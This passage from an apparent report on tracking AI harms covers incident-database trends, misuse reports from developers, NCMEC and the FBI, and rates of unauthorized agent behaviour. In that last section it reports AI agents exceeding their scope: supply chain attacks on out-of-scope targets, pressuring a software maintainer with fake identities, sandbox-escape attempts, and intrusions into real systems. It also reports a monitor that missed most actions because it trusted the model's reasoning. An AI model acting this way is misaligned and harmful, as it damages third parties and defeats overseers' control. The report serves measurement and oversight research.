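| Phase | What it means |
|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | No recorded incidents, perhaps because nobody detected them |
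| Rare occurrence | Occasional incidents at a low rate for the amount of use |
| Rapid expansion, unmitigated | Incidents grow faster than use, with no effective controls |
| Endemic, unmitigated | Incidents settle at a high rate |
| Endemic, mitigated | Incidents continue, but less often and with less severe harm |
| Rare, mitigated | Incidents are infrequent and mild because controls work |

The researchers wanted such judgments to rest on more than counts because a confident claim can spread quickly. A post on the AI Incident Database's blog called deepfake fraud "a default business model", and four days later The Guardian reported in a headline that a "study" had found such fraud on an industrial scale.

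Their method applies up to three corrections before it assigns a phase. The first adjusts for the delay before incidents reach the database. For self-driving incidents, that delay averaged 170 days, but a few old incidents raise the average, and the fitted curve puts the median at about 17 days. Because of the delay, counts for recent months are too low, so the method scales them up according to how long past incidents took to appear. The second correction divides incidents by a measure of use. The third uses Google searches to estimate how much of a rise in incident counts comes from public attention. The researchers applied it only to deepfakes, because they judged that bursts of attention to self-driving cars were too short to distort the trend.

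The researchers then tested the method on self-driving cars, whose incidents are better recorded. In California, companies that test autonomous vehicles on public roads must report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year, or face penalties. The researchers assigned a phase to each month twice, once from the AI Incident Database's 75 self-driving incidents and once from the mandatory collision reports, and compared the results for the months both records cover.

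The two sets of phases agreed in 15.3% of months, and chance alone would have produced 9.7%. The usual measure of agreement beyond chance is Cohen's kappa, where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The monthly counts were also only weakly correlated (r = 0.12), and shifting one series by up to six months to allow for slow reporting did not produce a significant correlation. A search for sudden changes found five in the collision reports and three in the database, but only two matched. The paper lists the comparison as 85 months long, but its stated dates, January 2019 to February 2025, span 74, so the exact percentages may need correcting.

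Part of the disagreement arises because the two sources cover different crashes. The database includes crashes outside California and crashes involving Teslas with a human driver supervising, while the mandatory reports include minor collisions that no newspaper would cover. The database also never had more than four incidents in a month and had none in about half the months, which makes any monthly label unstable. The low kappa shows that a formula applied to news-based counts cannot recover the month-to-month pattern in a much fuller record, but it does not prove that the database misses serious crashes.

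The phase labels can also conflict with their own definitions. The method used the database to place self-driving cars in rapid expansion in February 2025. Incidents in that phase are defined as growing faster than use, but Abraham and colleagues attribute the result to more cars on the road.

They conclude that experts should assign the phases, with the statistics as one input. To demonstrate this, they set aside the Tesla incidents, read the remaining reports and identified three turning points: Waymo's first recorded incident in California in 2016, the arrival of its competitor Cruise in 2022, and Cruise's withdrawal in 2023. This reading is sensible, but the researchers already knew the history, so it is weak evidence that an expert panel could find such changes in an unfamiliar field. They acknowledge that the turning points show changes in how many cars were on the road, not in how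 dangerous each car was.

### Deepfakes and a weak measure of use

There is no mandatory record of deepfakes to check incident counts against. Abraham and colleagues used 296 incidents from the AI Incident Database and estimated exposure from GitHub, a website where programmers share code and can star projects, much like bookmarking them. They added up the stars for eight popular deepfake programs, halving each star's weight every 24 months.

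After adjusting for stars and Google searches, the researchers found a lasting rise in March 2022, about a year before the raw count surged. The adjusted level then stayed 0.43 standard deviations above the average for 43 months. They interpret this as a shift to a permanently higher level of harm. The result held when they changed the half-life and other settings.

Those checks do not test whether stars track use. Someone may star a program and never make a fake, and a criminal may make thousands without starring anything. People who use a commercial app add no stars. If use grew much faster than stars after 2022, harm per fake could have stayed flat or fallen while the adjusted level rose. The researchers describe the result as a pattern in reporting relative to the availability of tools, not a measure of risk per use.

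The choice of phase also depended on judgment. Deepfakes came out as endemic and mitigated under the full six-phase rules, but Abraham and colleagues chose "unmitigated" because nobody had shown that any intervention reduced deepfake risk overall. That may well be right, but it is based on their view of the policies rather than on the incident data.

### Crashes per mile

California's collision records for self-driving cars show what is needed to track harm reliably over time. State rules set a standard definition of a collision and require companies to report each one, so the share of collisions reported should be high and fairly steady. Companies also report their mileage, so an analyst can calculate collisions per million miles and compare one year or company with another.

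Dividing incidents by miles driven can change the conclusion. The number of self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database was roughly flat between December 2020 and November 2024, but the number per million miles driven in California fell by an average of 0.023 each month. Abraham and colleagues take this as a sign that the number of incidents reflects growth in driving rather than worsening safety. However, the trend is not statistically significant (p = 0.274), so the data fit a constant rate about as well as a falling one. The calculation is also weakened by its reliance on incidents reported in the news, which could be avoided by dividing the mandatory collision reports by the same mileage.

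Even with complete reports, a collision rate is reliable only if it covers many miles. In an invented example, a company has 20 collisions in 2 million miles one year and 35 in 5 million the next. Collisions rise by 75%, but the rate falls from 10 per million miles to 7. Chance gives each rate a typical error of one or two collisions per million miles, so the company could not yet be sure that its cars had become safer.

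A fair comparison with human drivers would use only crashes that both companies and drivers are sure to report, such as those with serious injuries, because a company must report a scraped bumper, while a human driver may never tell anyone about one. It would also have to compare driving on similar roads, because highway and city miles carry different risks.

### How reporting laws would change the series

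Laws could create similar records for other AI systems, but the duties so far apply to different companies and start at different times.

| Place | Who must report | When the duty applies |
|---|---|---|
| California | Companies testing self-driving cars, for every collision | Already in force |
| California | Large AI developers, for critical safety incidents, under SB 53 | Since January 2026 |
| EU | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, for serious incidents | Since August 2025 |
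| EU | Providers of high-risk AI systems, for serious incidents | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| New York | Developers of the most advanced models, under the RAISE Act | From January 1, 2027 |

In April 2026, Santoro expected the EU's reporting rules to take effect that August. But in July the EU postponed its requirements for high-risk systems, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). These systems include software for hiring, a field where Santoro found no usable denominator, so a mandatory record for hiring software is at least a year away.

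The laws for AI developers are all less useful for measurement than California's collision rules unless regulators also collect figures on use. A list of critical incidents at large developers would improve the incident counts, but the counts could still rise because the number of users grew. The reports also go to governments, which may not publish them, in which case the public databases would gain nothing.

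If the reports do become public, later incident counts will not be comparable with earlier ones. In a hypothetical case where a new law raised the chance of an incident being reported from 10% to 60%, the recorded total would rise sixfold with no change in harm. The gap between records can be wide in practice too. In California, the mandatory record had up to 22 collisions in a month, while the AI Incident Database never had more than four.

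The OECD plans changes that would have the same effect on its monitor. It is preparing a way for people to submit incidents directly, and it intends to add court rulings and regulators' decisions to the news reports.

When a database adds a new kind of source, its operators can keep its totals more comparable over time by labeling each entry with its source and continuing to publish a total from news reports alone. Analysts could then compare the old and new totals over a few years. They are unlikely to find a fixed ratio for converting one into the other, because monthly counts from the two records in California were barely correlated.

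## Misuse reports from developers, hotlines and police

Most entries in the incident databases come from news stories, but some organizations see misuse more directly. AI developers find abusive accounts on their own services and ban them. Hotlines for child sexual abuse material receive reports from online platforms, and police and consumer agencies receive complaints from victims.

Developers, hotlines and police each see a different part of the same crime. In August 2025 the US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) warned the public about fake law firms that offered to recover money for victims of earlier scams. Six months later, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) described a group of ChatGPT accounts that the company had banned for running such a scheme, very likely from Cambodia. OpenAI could see the messages the scammers drafted and translated, but it could not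 verify how much money they took. The FBI collects reports of victims' losses, but victims often don't know what software the scammers used.

### Developers' threat reports

OpenAI began publishing threat reports in 2024, and Anthropic and Google publish them too. OpenAI's reports are mainly case studies that describe who was behind a group of accounts, how they used the model and what effect they had.

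OpenAI's misuse reports vary in timing and scope. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) came out in February 2025, and *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) followed in June with 10 cases, from job scams to espionage. The February 2026 report had seven cases. The *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) covered influence operations linked to China, and *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), published in July, covered a single group. A chart of these cases would fall from 10 to 7 to 1 because OpenAI changed what it published, whether or not misuse declined.

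*OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, gives the closest thing to a total, a running count of more than 40 networks since 2024. That count can only rise, and a network can be a handful of accounts or part of an organization with hundreds of staff. The summary of the February 2026 report gives no total for banned accounts and no rate per user.

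Even a complete count of bans could rise because OpenAI got better at finding misuse. *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI* (Schneier, 2025) quotes the company describing AI as "a force multiplier for our expert investigative teams". Outside tips also matter. The July 2026 investigation, for example, began with a lead from WhatsApp. Because better models help both investigators and criminals, detection may improve while misuse grows.

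Bans also reveal little about people who switch to another model. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that it was increasingly finding groups that appeared to use several models. One user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan an influence operation against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the operation had gone ahead without its help. The wider effort ran Chinese models on its own computers, where OpenAI could not see the activity.

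The case studies contain some evidence about uplift. Some AI-written posts in influence operations got tens of thousands of views, while others from the same batch got almost none. OpenAI thinks the popularity of the posting accounts mattered more than the use of AI. This suggests the uplift was small, although OpenAI had no similar operations without AI to compare these with.

### One intercepted attack

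In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that it had intercepted a large-scale espionage campaign in which attackers used its coding assistant, Claude Code. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) reports the company's view that AI had reached an "inflection point" in cybersecurity, where it could be useful for both good and bad.

The disclosure is good evidence that attackers attempt such campaigns, and defenders can study how this one worked. But a single case cannot show an inflection point, which is a change in a trend. To show that, Anthropic would also have to publish how many comparable campaigns it had found in earlier periods using the same methods.

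The number of campaigns Anthropic missed also matters. If it catches every campaign of this kind on its service, there was one, but if it catches 5% of them, one detection suggests about 20. That estimate is very rough because it rests on a single case.

Companies, like newspapers, may also stop announcing such attacks once they become routine.

### Reports to a child-abuse hotline

The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs the CyberTipline, the US hotline for suspected child sexual exploitation. US companies must report to it when they become aware of abuse material on their services. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* gives yearly totals since 2023 for reports linked to generative AI. The total rose about 22-fold in 2025, but Amazon AI Services alone filed most of that year's reports.

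| Reports linked to generative AI | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reports | 4,700 | 67,000 | 1.5 million |
| From Amazon AI Services | n/a | At most 30,759 | 1.1 million |
| From everyone else | n/a | 36,000 to 67,000 | About 330,000 |

The public misunderstood these figures for months. In July 2025 The New York Times reported that companies had filed 485,000 AI-related reports in the first half of the year, under a headline about AI-generated abuse images "flooding the internet". Amazon had filed 380,000 of them. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* traces the confusion to the reporting form's single "Generative AI" checkbox. Some companies tick it for new AI-generated images, and others for a user's text request or for old images found in a model's training data.

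Amazon's reports were about training data, which it had scanned for matches to known abuse images using hashes (digital fingerprints of files). In January 2026 Amazon told Bloomberg that none of its reports involved AI-generated material. It had also deliberately set a loose standard for a match, which produced many false positives, so some of the files were not abuse material.

NCMEC could do little with Amazon's reports. The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026) quotes Fallon McNulty, who runs the CyberTipline, as saying that Amazon gave "very little to almost no information" about where the material came from. Amazon says, according to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, that it warned NCMEC in 2024 that it would not have enough information for actionable reports.

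Without Amazon, the rise is much smaller but still large. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) sorts the other 2025 reports into six groups, which add up to about 330,000. The 2024 total without Amazon is less certain. Pfefferkorn gives 30,759 reports of all kinds from Amazon AI Services that year, but it is unclear how many had the box ticked. Reports from everyone else rose about fivefold in 2025 if none did, and about ninefold if all did.

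NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts more than 182,000 reports of people who possessed AI-generated abuse material, or made or tried to make it. That is almost three times as many as all AI-linked reports in 2024. These full-year figures make it hard to accept Pfefferkorn's conclusion, reached in January 2026 before they were published, that there had never been a massive increase in such material.

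The size of the problem still depends on which reports one counts. About 145,000 of the 182,000 involve people who used AI tools on existing abuse files without typing a prompt, and another 30,000 involve attempts to generate material from an uploaded file and a prompt. Only about 7,000 involve people generating or possessing AI-generated material. Another 133,000 reports, not included in the 182,000, lack enough information to show how people used AI.

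Without Amazon's reports, the series still depends heavily on OpenAI, which filed 75,000 of the remaining 105,000 reports, or about 71%, in the first half of 2025. If OpenAI had doubled the share of misuse it detects, the remaining total could have risen by about 70% with no change in what people did.

NCMEC's staff provide a partial check on the companies' labeling. From 2023 to 2025, the staff labeled more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated, while companies flagged just over 11,000. But the staff can only label files that somebody sends them, so their count also depends on how much companies report.

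A change in the law can have an even larger effect. Platforms filed 8,480 reports of child sex trafficking in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025, after the REPORT Act made such reports mandatory. NCMEC attributes this twelvefold rise directly to the law and considers the new figures more realistic. It would be a serious mistake to read them as a twelvefold rise in trafficking itself.

By the end of 2025, NCMEC also knew of more than 275 children harmed by AI-generated abuse material. This count depends on how many cases investigators solve and surely misses many children, but a company's scan of its training data would not inflate it.

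### Complaints to the FBI

Victims of online crime in the United States can file a complaint with the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) notes that the center's 2025 report was the first to include losses from AI-related scams. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 22,364 complaints about these scams (2.2% of all complaints), with losses of $893 million (4.3% of all reported losses).

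| Crime | AI-related complaints | AI-related losses | Share of all losses from that crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Technical support fraud | 574 | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and similar fraud | 626 | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Extortion | 1,764 | $3 million | 2.4% |
| Ransomware | 16 | $0 | 0% |
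| All AI-related complaints | 22,364 | $893 million | 4.3% |

IC3 labels a complaint "AI related" if it mentions artificial intelligence. The label describes a tool used in the crime, and IC3 uses it only for tracking. This definition can lead IC3 to undercount or overcount crimes that involve AI. A victim who never suspects that a chatbot wrote the messages will not mention AI, so the complaint will be missed. A complaint about a fake fund that promised profits from "AI trading" could be counted even if the scammers used no AI.

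The FBI thinks it is missing many cases because many victims do not realize how far AI may be involved. It cites the gap between the $632 million in AI-related investment losses and the more than $8 billion lost to investment scams overall. That gap alone cannot show an undercount, because it would also appear if most scammers did not use AI. An undercount is still likely, because modern chatbots write fluently enough that few victims could tell a scammer was using one.

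There is only one year of data on AI-related losses, so there is no trend yet. Total losses rose by about $4.3 billion between 2024 and 2025. Even if every dollar of AI-related loss were new, it would account for only about a fifth of that increase. Next year's AI figure may rise just because more people recognize AI or know to mention it.

Dollar losses indicate severity better than complaint counts do, but they leave out some of the damage. The FBI's ransomware figure excludes lost business, wages, equipment and the cost of outside repairs. In SaferAI's ransomware model, recovery costs made up about 80% of the loss from a successful attack. A large rise in AI-assisted ransomware could therefore have little effect on the FBI's figures. Many victims also never file a complaint, and AARP, an organization for older Americans, considers the reported losses only a fraction of the total.

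A few victims can also account for much of the total loss. People aged 60 and over filed about 14% of the AI-related complaints but reported 39% of the losses, an average of about $112,000 each. Publishing the median loss as well as the total would show whether the typical loss was growing or a few people had lost very large sums.

These losses also do not measure uplift, because criminals ran investment and romance scams long before chatbots, and some of these victims would have lost money anyway.

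### The eightfold rise in malicious use

Booth reports that incidents of malicious AI use, especially for scams and disinformation, have risen eightfold since 2022. Malicious use grew faster than any other type of incident. If the figure runs through 2025, these incidents doubled each year on average.

The figure comes from the AI Incident Database, which draws on news reports. The MIT team sorted the incidents by type using a language model that has not yet been fully validated. Atherton told Booth that the overall rise in incidents is partly due to closer media attention to AI.

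General growth in media interest in AI probably does not explain all of the rise in malicious incidents. The database's total grew by about 50% a year from 2022 to 2024 and reached 362 incidents in 2025, which implies about a 3.5-fold rise since 2022. Malicious incidents grew more than twice as much. Reports of AI-generated misinformation and discrimination fell in 2025, so the extra attention did not increase reports in every category, though journalists may have become particularly interested in deepfakes and scams.

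Even an eightfold rise may leave out much of the growth in volume. After an update to xAI's chatbot Grok in December 2025, people used it to sexualize images of real women and minors. One estimate put its output at 6,700 such images an hour, yet the episode could count as a single incident.

Developers' reports cannot easily fill this gap. More than a third of the incidents since 2023 involve an AI system whose developer is unknown, so no developer can match them to accounts on its own service. News stories usually name the platform where a scam appeared, but Atherton points out that they often leave out the tools scammers used to make it.

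### What would make the records usable

The simplest improvement is to keep the definitions fixed. NCMEC could report the same groups every year as it did in 2025 and separate old material found in training data from new material made with AI. It is modernizing its reporting system to allow more detail, but it told Pfefferkorn that the results will only be as good as the information companies choose to provide. NCMEC could also show each total with and without the largest reporter. Amazon's reports improved in early 2026, so the number of reports NCMEC can use may rise this year even if Amazon finds no more material.

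Developers could publish bans per million users. They would need to say whether a ban applies to an account, a person or a network, because one scammer can open many accounts and return after a ban. Even then, a falling ban rate could mean either less misuse or worse detection.

Planted cases would help distinguish the two. A developer could have testers open accounts that imitate scammers or hackers, without telling the team that looks for misuse, and record what share the team catches. Dividing the number of real bans by that share gives an estimate of the total number of abusive accounts.

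| Measure | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 3,000 | 4,500 |
| Planted accounts caught | 60 of 200 (30%) | 120 of 200 (60%) |
| Estimated abusive accounts | 10,000 | 7,500 |
| Users | 500 million | 1 billion |
| Bans per million users | 6 | 4.5 |
| Estimated abusive accounts per million users | 20 | 7.5 |

Bans rise by half even though the estimated number of abusive accounts falls by a quarter. With 200 planted accounts, chance alone could put the first year's estimate anywhere from about 8,300 to 12,700. A larger problem is that testers can only imitate misuse they know about. The method will underestimate misuse if real criminals hide better than the testers do, and overestimate it if the developer bans many innocent users.

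Comparing records from different organizations is another way to estimate total misuse. Suppose developers know of 40 scam networks, police know of 50, and 10 are on both lists. Developers have found 10 of the 50 networks known to police, or 20%. If they have found the same share of all networks, there are 40/0.2 = 200 in total. This works only if the two lists are independent, but developers and police pass each other tips, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low.

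Police could improve the loss figures by examining the computers they often seize in raids on scam centers, instead of relying on what victims noticed. They could check a random sample of those machines to find what share of the operations used AI, then match the operations to victims' complaints to estimate the losses. The sample would overrepresent groups that are easy to catch, but repeating it every year with the same questions could show whether AI's share of fraud losses was rising.

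## Records of AI agents acting without authorization

Neither misuse reports nor capability scores show how often an agent does something harmful that nobody requested. Misuse reports cover people who use AI to do harm, and capability scores measure what a system can do when asked.

Evaluators measure unrequested behavior by running the same test many times and publishing the share of runs in which an agent exceeds its instructions. Companies also disclose individual incidents, but outsiders rarely know how many opportunities the agents had to exceed their instructions or how many incidents went unreported.

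### Rates from repeated trials

In September 2026 AISI published results for three OpenAI models in simulated cyber tests. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed a supply chain attack on targets outside the scope of the test in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. A supply chain attack tampers with software that other people rely on. AISI had switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block such activity.

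Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgment, which it sometimes treated as approval. A supervisor who said no might have prevented some of the attacks, so the 29.2% partly reflects how AISI set up the replies. But Astra still occasionally completed attacks after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, so vague instructions can't explain all the attacks.

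The percentages count completed attacks, so they depend on both a model's propensity to attack and its skill. GPT-5.5 could have scored zero because it never tried or because it tried and failed. However, AISI found that Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activity more often than the older models, which suggests that skill doesn't fully explain the difference.

In July, agents in another AISI test acted against real people and organizations. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cyber challenge across seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused. AISI found no resulting harm.

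AISI gives enough detail to work out separate rates for the two models involved.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 10% to 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0% to 15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |

These intervals understate the uncertainty because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had created.

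The conditions also made such behavior more likely. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, disabled the classifiers and given no specific instruction against deceiving people. In some runs, a mistake in the task description made the challenge seem impossible to solve within its scope. Agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed, so the mistake was not the only cause.

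### Four rates for one model

GPT-5.6 Sol has at least four published rates of unrequested behavior, and the highest is more than 90 times the lowest.

| Test | What counts as an event | Rate for GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's cyber evaluations, published in July | Any attempt to cheat | 12.6% of runs |
| AISI's simulations, published in September | A completed supply chain attack | 6.3% of runs |
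| AISI's July runs with internet access | Unsanctioned action on the live internet | 2.9% of runs |
| OpenAI's simulation, published in September | A serious flag for misbehavior | About 0.13 per 100 tasks |

The cheating rate comes from Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), which also gives a rate of 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. AISI defines cheating as any out-of-scope or prohibited action taken to achieve the task's goal, so the rate includes behavior much milder than attacking somebody else's software.

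The OpenAI rate comes from Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, which reports 73 serious flags for Sol and 34 for Astra. The rate in the table assumes both models did the same 54,218 tasks. By this measure, Astra misbehaves about half as often as Sol, but it completed attacks almost five times as often in AISI's simulations.

Both results can be correct, because an average over many kinds of task can improve while behavior in difficult cyber tasks gets worse. OpenAI concludes that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall, but even in OpenAI's simulation, Astra received more flags than Sol for searching for credentials. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) now cautions that a lack of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

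### How test conditions change the rate

After its models broke into outside systems, Anthropic built simulations to see which models would behave similarly. One was a hacking challenge that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. Anthropic counted runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. Another set of tasks required the model to cross the boundary of its sandbox, the closed environment in which it runs.

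| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking challenge | Attempted sandbox escape |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Sonnet 4.6 did better than Mythos 5 in the hacking challenge but worse in the sandbox tasks, so neither test gives a general ranking. The rates also don't follow capability, since Mythos 5.1 is the most capable model in the table but behaved much better than Mythos 5 in both tests.

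Simulations like these can exaggerate the danger. Anthropic used an automated auditor that tries to provoke bad behavior, and the company doesn't know how often impossible tasks occur in ordinary use. In every run with a severely harmful action, the model's written reasoning correctly treated at least part of the situation as fake.

Runs in which a model says it is in a simulation are still worth examining. During the real breach, Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation while it attacked real systems. When researchers edited the record to make the evidence of real targets clearer, the model acknowledged a greater chance of harm but usually continued. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

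Tests can also hide the behavior, since models sometimes recognize that they are being tested. AISI calls this the main limitation of its September results. Tests also miss situations nobody thought to include. Anthropic's pre-release tests never combined an unsolvable cyber task with mixed signals about whether the targets were real, and they did not reveal how badly Mythos 5 could behave.

Small changes in wording can affect how often a model acts without authorization more than the choice of model does. Anthropic replayed part of the incident in which Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company. The model engaged with the company's system in about 69% of replays, and in 67% when researchers added evidence that the company was real. A notice that access was not permitted reduced the rate to 23%, and in most of those cases the model only read information. An explicit note from the operator reduced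 the rate to zero. Two evaluators could therefore get very different rates from the same model if only one stated the limits clearly.

A model's name can also cover several versions with different tendencies. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5 and released the one trained without certain exercises meant to teach it to respect boundaries, partly because employees found it more usable. Anthropic now considers this a mistake. In a later test of biased reasoning, the released version had a median score of 4 and a version trained with more of those exercises had a median of 2, where 10 is the worst score.

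### Disclosed events in 2026

The main disclosed cases involved models from four companies, but outside evaluators were running some of the tests.

| Developer and case | Event | Discovery | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: an early Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems | January | August | September |
| Anthropic: three other models broke into outside systems | From April | By July 30 | July 30 |
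| OpenAI: agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models | July 9–13 | By July 16 | July 16 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI: agents acted against real people in AISI's test | July 25–28 | July 28 | August 4 |
| OpenAI: models broke into a real website in a test by its partner Irregular | n/a | n/a | August 4 |
| Meta: a system gained access it should not have had | n/a | n/a | By September 20 |
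| OpenAI: an agent broke into an Australian government website | n/a | n/a | By September 24 |
| OpenAI: an agent in a training run reached an outside chatbot | September 20 | Within minutes | Late September |
| Google: agents probed the website of Epoch AI | October 20 | October | By November 16 |

The dates for the Hugging Face attack and the September training run come from IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), the earliest of the three incidents Anthropic disclosed in July happened in April.

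The Google case shows how hard it can be to attribute an event to a company. According to andreyex.ru's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, the research firm Trajectory Labs gave about 40 agents an impossible task and repeatedly told them never to give up. The firm said the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not independently confirm this.

Six of the cases became public within 20 days, starting with Hugging Face's announcement on July 16. Anthropic disclosed three on July 30. Around the same time, OpenAI added four more services to the list of those its agents had reached in the Hugging Face incident, according to Abdullahi's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026). AISI's case and OpenAI's Irregular case became public later, both on the same day, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of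 OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

None of these cases was disclosed before mid-July, and six had been disclosed by August 4. The earliest happened in January, but Anthropic disclosed it about eight months later. Counting cases by event date gives a better picture of when agents misbehaved, although counts for the latest months will be too low at first, as they are in the incident databases.

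One company's disclosure probably encourages others to search their own records, and it makes admitting a problem less embarrassing. Anthropic found its first three cases by scanning about 141,000 records of test runs. It found the fourth after gathering more records for METR, then widened the search to 481 million records and found no other case as severe. AISI is also checking its past evaluations for behavior it may have missed.

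The incident rate in Anthropic's searches also depends heavily on which records are counted. The four incidents involved seven runs, or about one per 69 million records in the wider search. The first three involved six runs, or about one per 23,500 of the 141,000 records in which Anthropic thought the model might have had internet access. The second rate is more useful for judging danger, because a model with no internet connection could not have broken into an outside system.

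### How many events become public

California's November lawsuit against OpenAI offers a rough check on the company's disclosures. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents over 80 times during testing. According to IBTimes UK, the complaint says the company had publicly reported 27 such incidents. If both figures are right and use the same definition, OpenAI had publicly reported at most about a third of the incidents.

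No court has tested these claims, and a developer can lose control of an agent without the agent attacking anyone. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* quotes the complaint's allegation that OpenAI answered subpoenas with mostly public material and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has investigated openly and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major developer has identified.

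Mills (2026) reported a much larger figure in *Scoop*, citing unnamed sources who said that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were reviewing tens of thousands of problematic episodes. These include failed attempts and tests designed to provoke misbehavior, and most are not known to have caused harm. In one set of tests, where escaping the sandbox was the only way to finish the task, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape in 1.5% of runs. At that rate, a million such runs would produce 15,000 attempts, so a company could report more episodes just because it tested more.

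Totals also depend on what counts as one event. The AI Incident Database's *Supply chains* page lists AISI's 19 actions as one incident, though they occurred in 10 runs. *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026) gives a total of five known cases at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta by September 20, but Anthropic alone had disclosed four by then.

A model's written reasoning can also make its unauthorized actions harder to detect. When Anthropic tested one of its monitoring systems on the Mythos 5 breach, the system flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because it treated the targets as simulated, based on the model's reasoning. Without that reasoning, the system flagged about half of the actions.

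### Reports from ordinary use

Nearly all of these cases come from testing or training. AISI saw no clear sign of similar activity elsewhere, although Mills's sources said some of the episodes under review happened in the real world.

Researchers could look for such behavior in everyday use by collecting posts from people who say their AI systems ignored instructions or lied about what they had done. This behavior resembles scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues a goal its users did not give it. But a post rarely shows whether the system had such a goal or made a mistake, and a screenshot can leave out the instructions that led to the behavior. Like the incident counts, the number of posts would also rise with use and with people's willingness to report problems, even if AI systems behaved no worse.

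### What a continuing series would need

The simplest series would run every new model through the same scenarios, with the same instructions, tools and time limits, and report results with classifiers on and off. Some scenarios would have to be long, because the runs in which Anthropic's models broke into outside systems lasted 10 to 34 hours. Evaluators would also need to count attempts separately from successful attacks. In its simulation of the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic kept the technical steps simple so that the result would measure willingness rather than skill.

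Evaluators would need about 750 independent runs of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 6% to 3%. Detecting a difference between 29% and 6% would take far fewer.

A fixed set of test scenarios would lose value if developers trained their models to pass it. Anthropic has already made its new scenarios a standard part of testing before release. Evaluators could keep some scenarios secret and replace a few each year, running the old and new ones together to link the results. AISI found past incidents useful for designing tests, but warns that evaluators also need to find kinds of failure that no earlier model has shown.

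Developers could publish the number of unauthorized events per million hours of real agent use, much as California's records on self-driving cars can be used to calculate collisions per million miles. Showing that the rate is low would take many hours of use. Even zero events in 1 million hours would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 3 per million hours.

An hour of operation isn't comparable across agents with different access, so the figures would need separate totals for agents with internet access or special permissions. Faster models can also do more in an hour, so reporting the number of actions as well would show whether a rising hourly rate came from worse behavior or more activity.

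Outside investigators would have to check the logs, since a developer that searches less will find fewer events. Anthropic has given METR wide access for an initial eight weeks. OpenAI is letting four research organizations, including METR and Apollo Research, examine its internal systems. Inc. Russia reports that Apollo may study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and that OpenAI can withhold material for security or intellectual property reasons. Investigators with this kind of access can check a company's account of particular events, but to estimate a yearly rate they would need access to a random sample of all its agents' work.

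## What moves people's judgment of how dangerous AI is

Voters, investors and officials act on their own beliefs about AI's dangers, and most of them never read an evaluation or an agent's logs. In the longest-running American polls, public worry about AI was about the same in 2026 as in 2023, even though AI became more capable each year. This suggests that capability alone does not drive perceived risk.

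### Five steps from a capability gain to a priority

Before a better AI model changes what someone wants done about AI, that person has to:

1. notice that AI has improved
2. believe that the improvement is real
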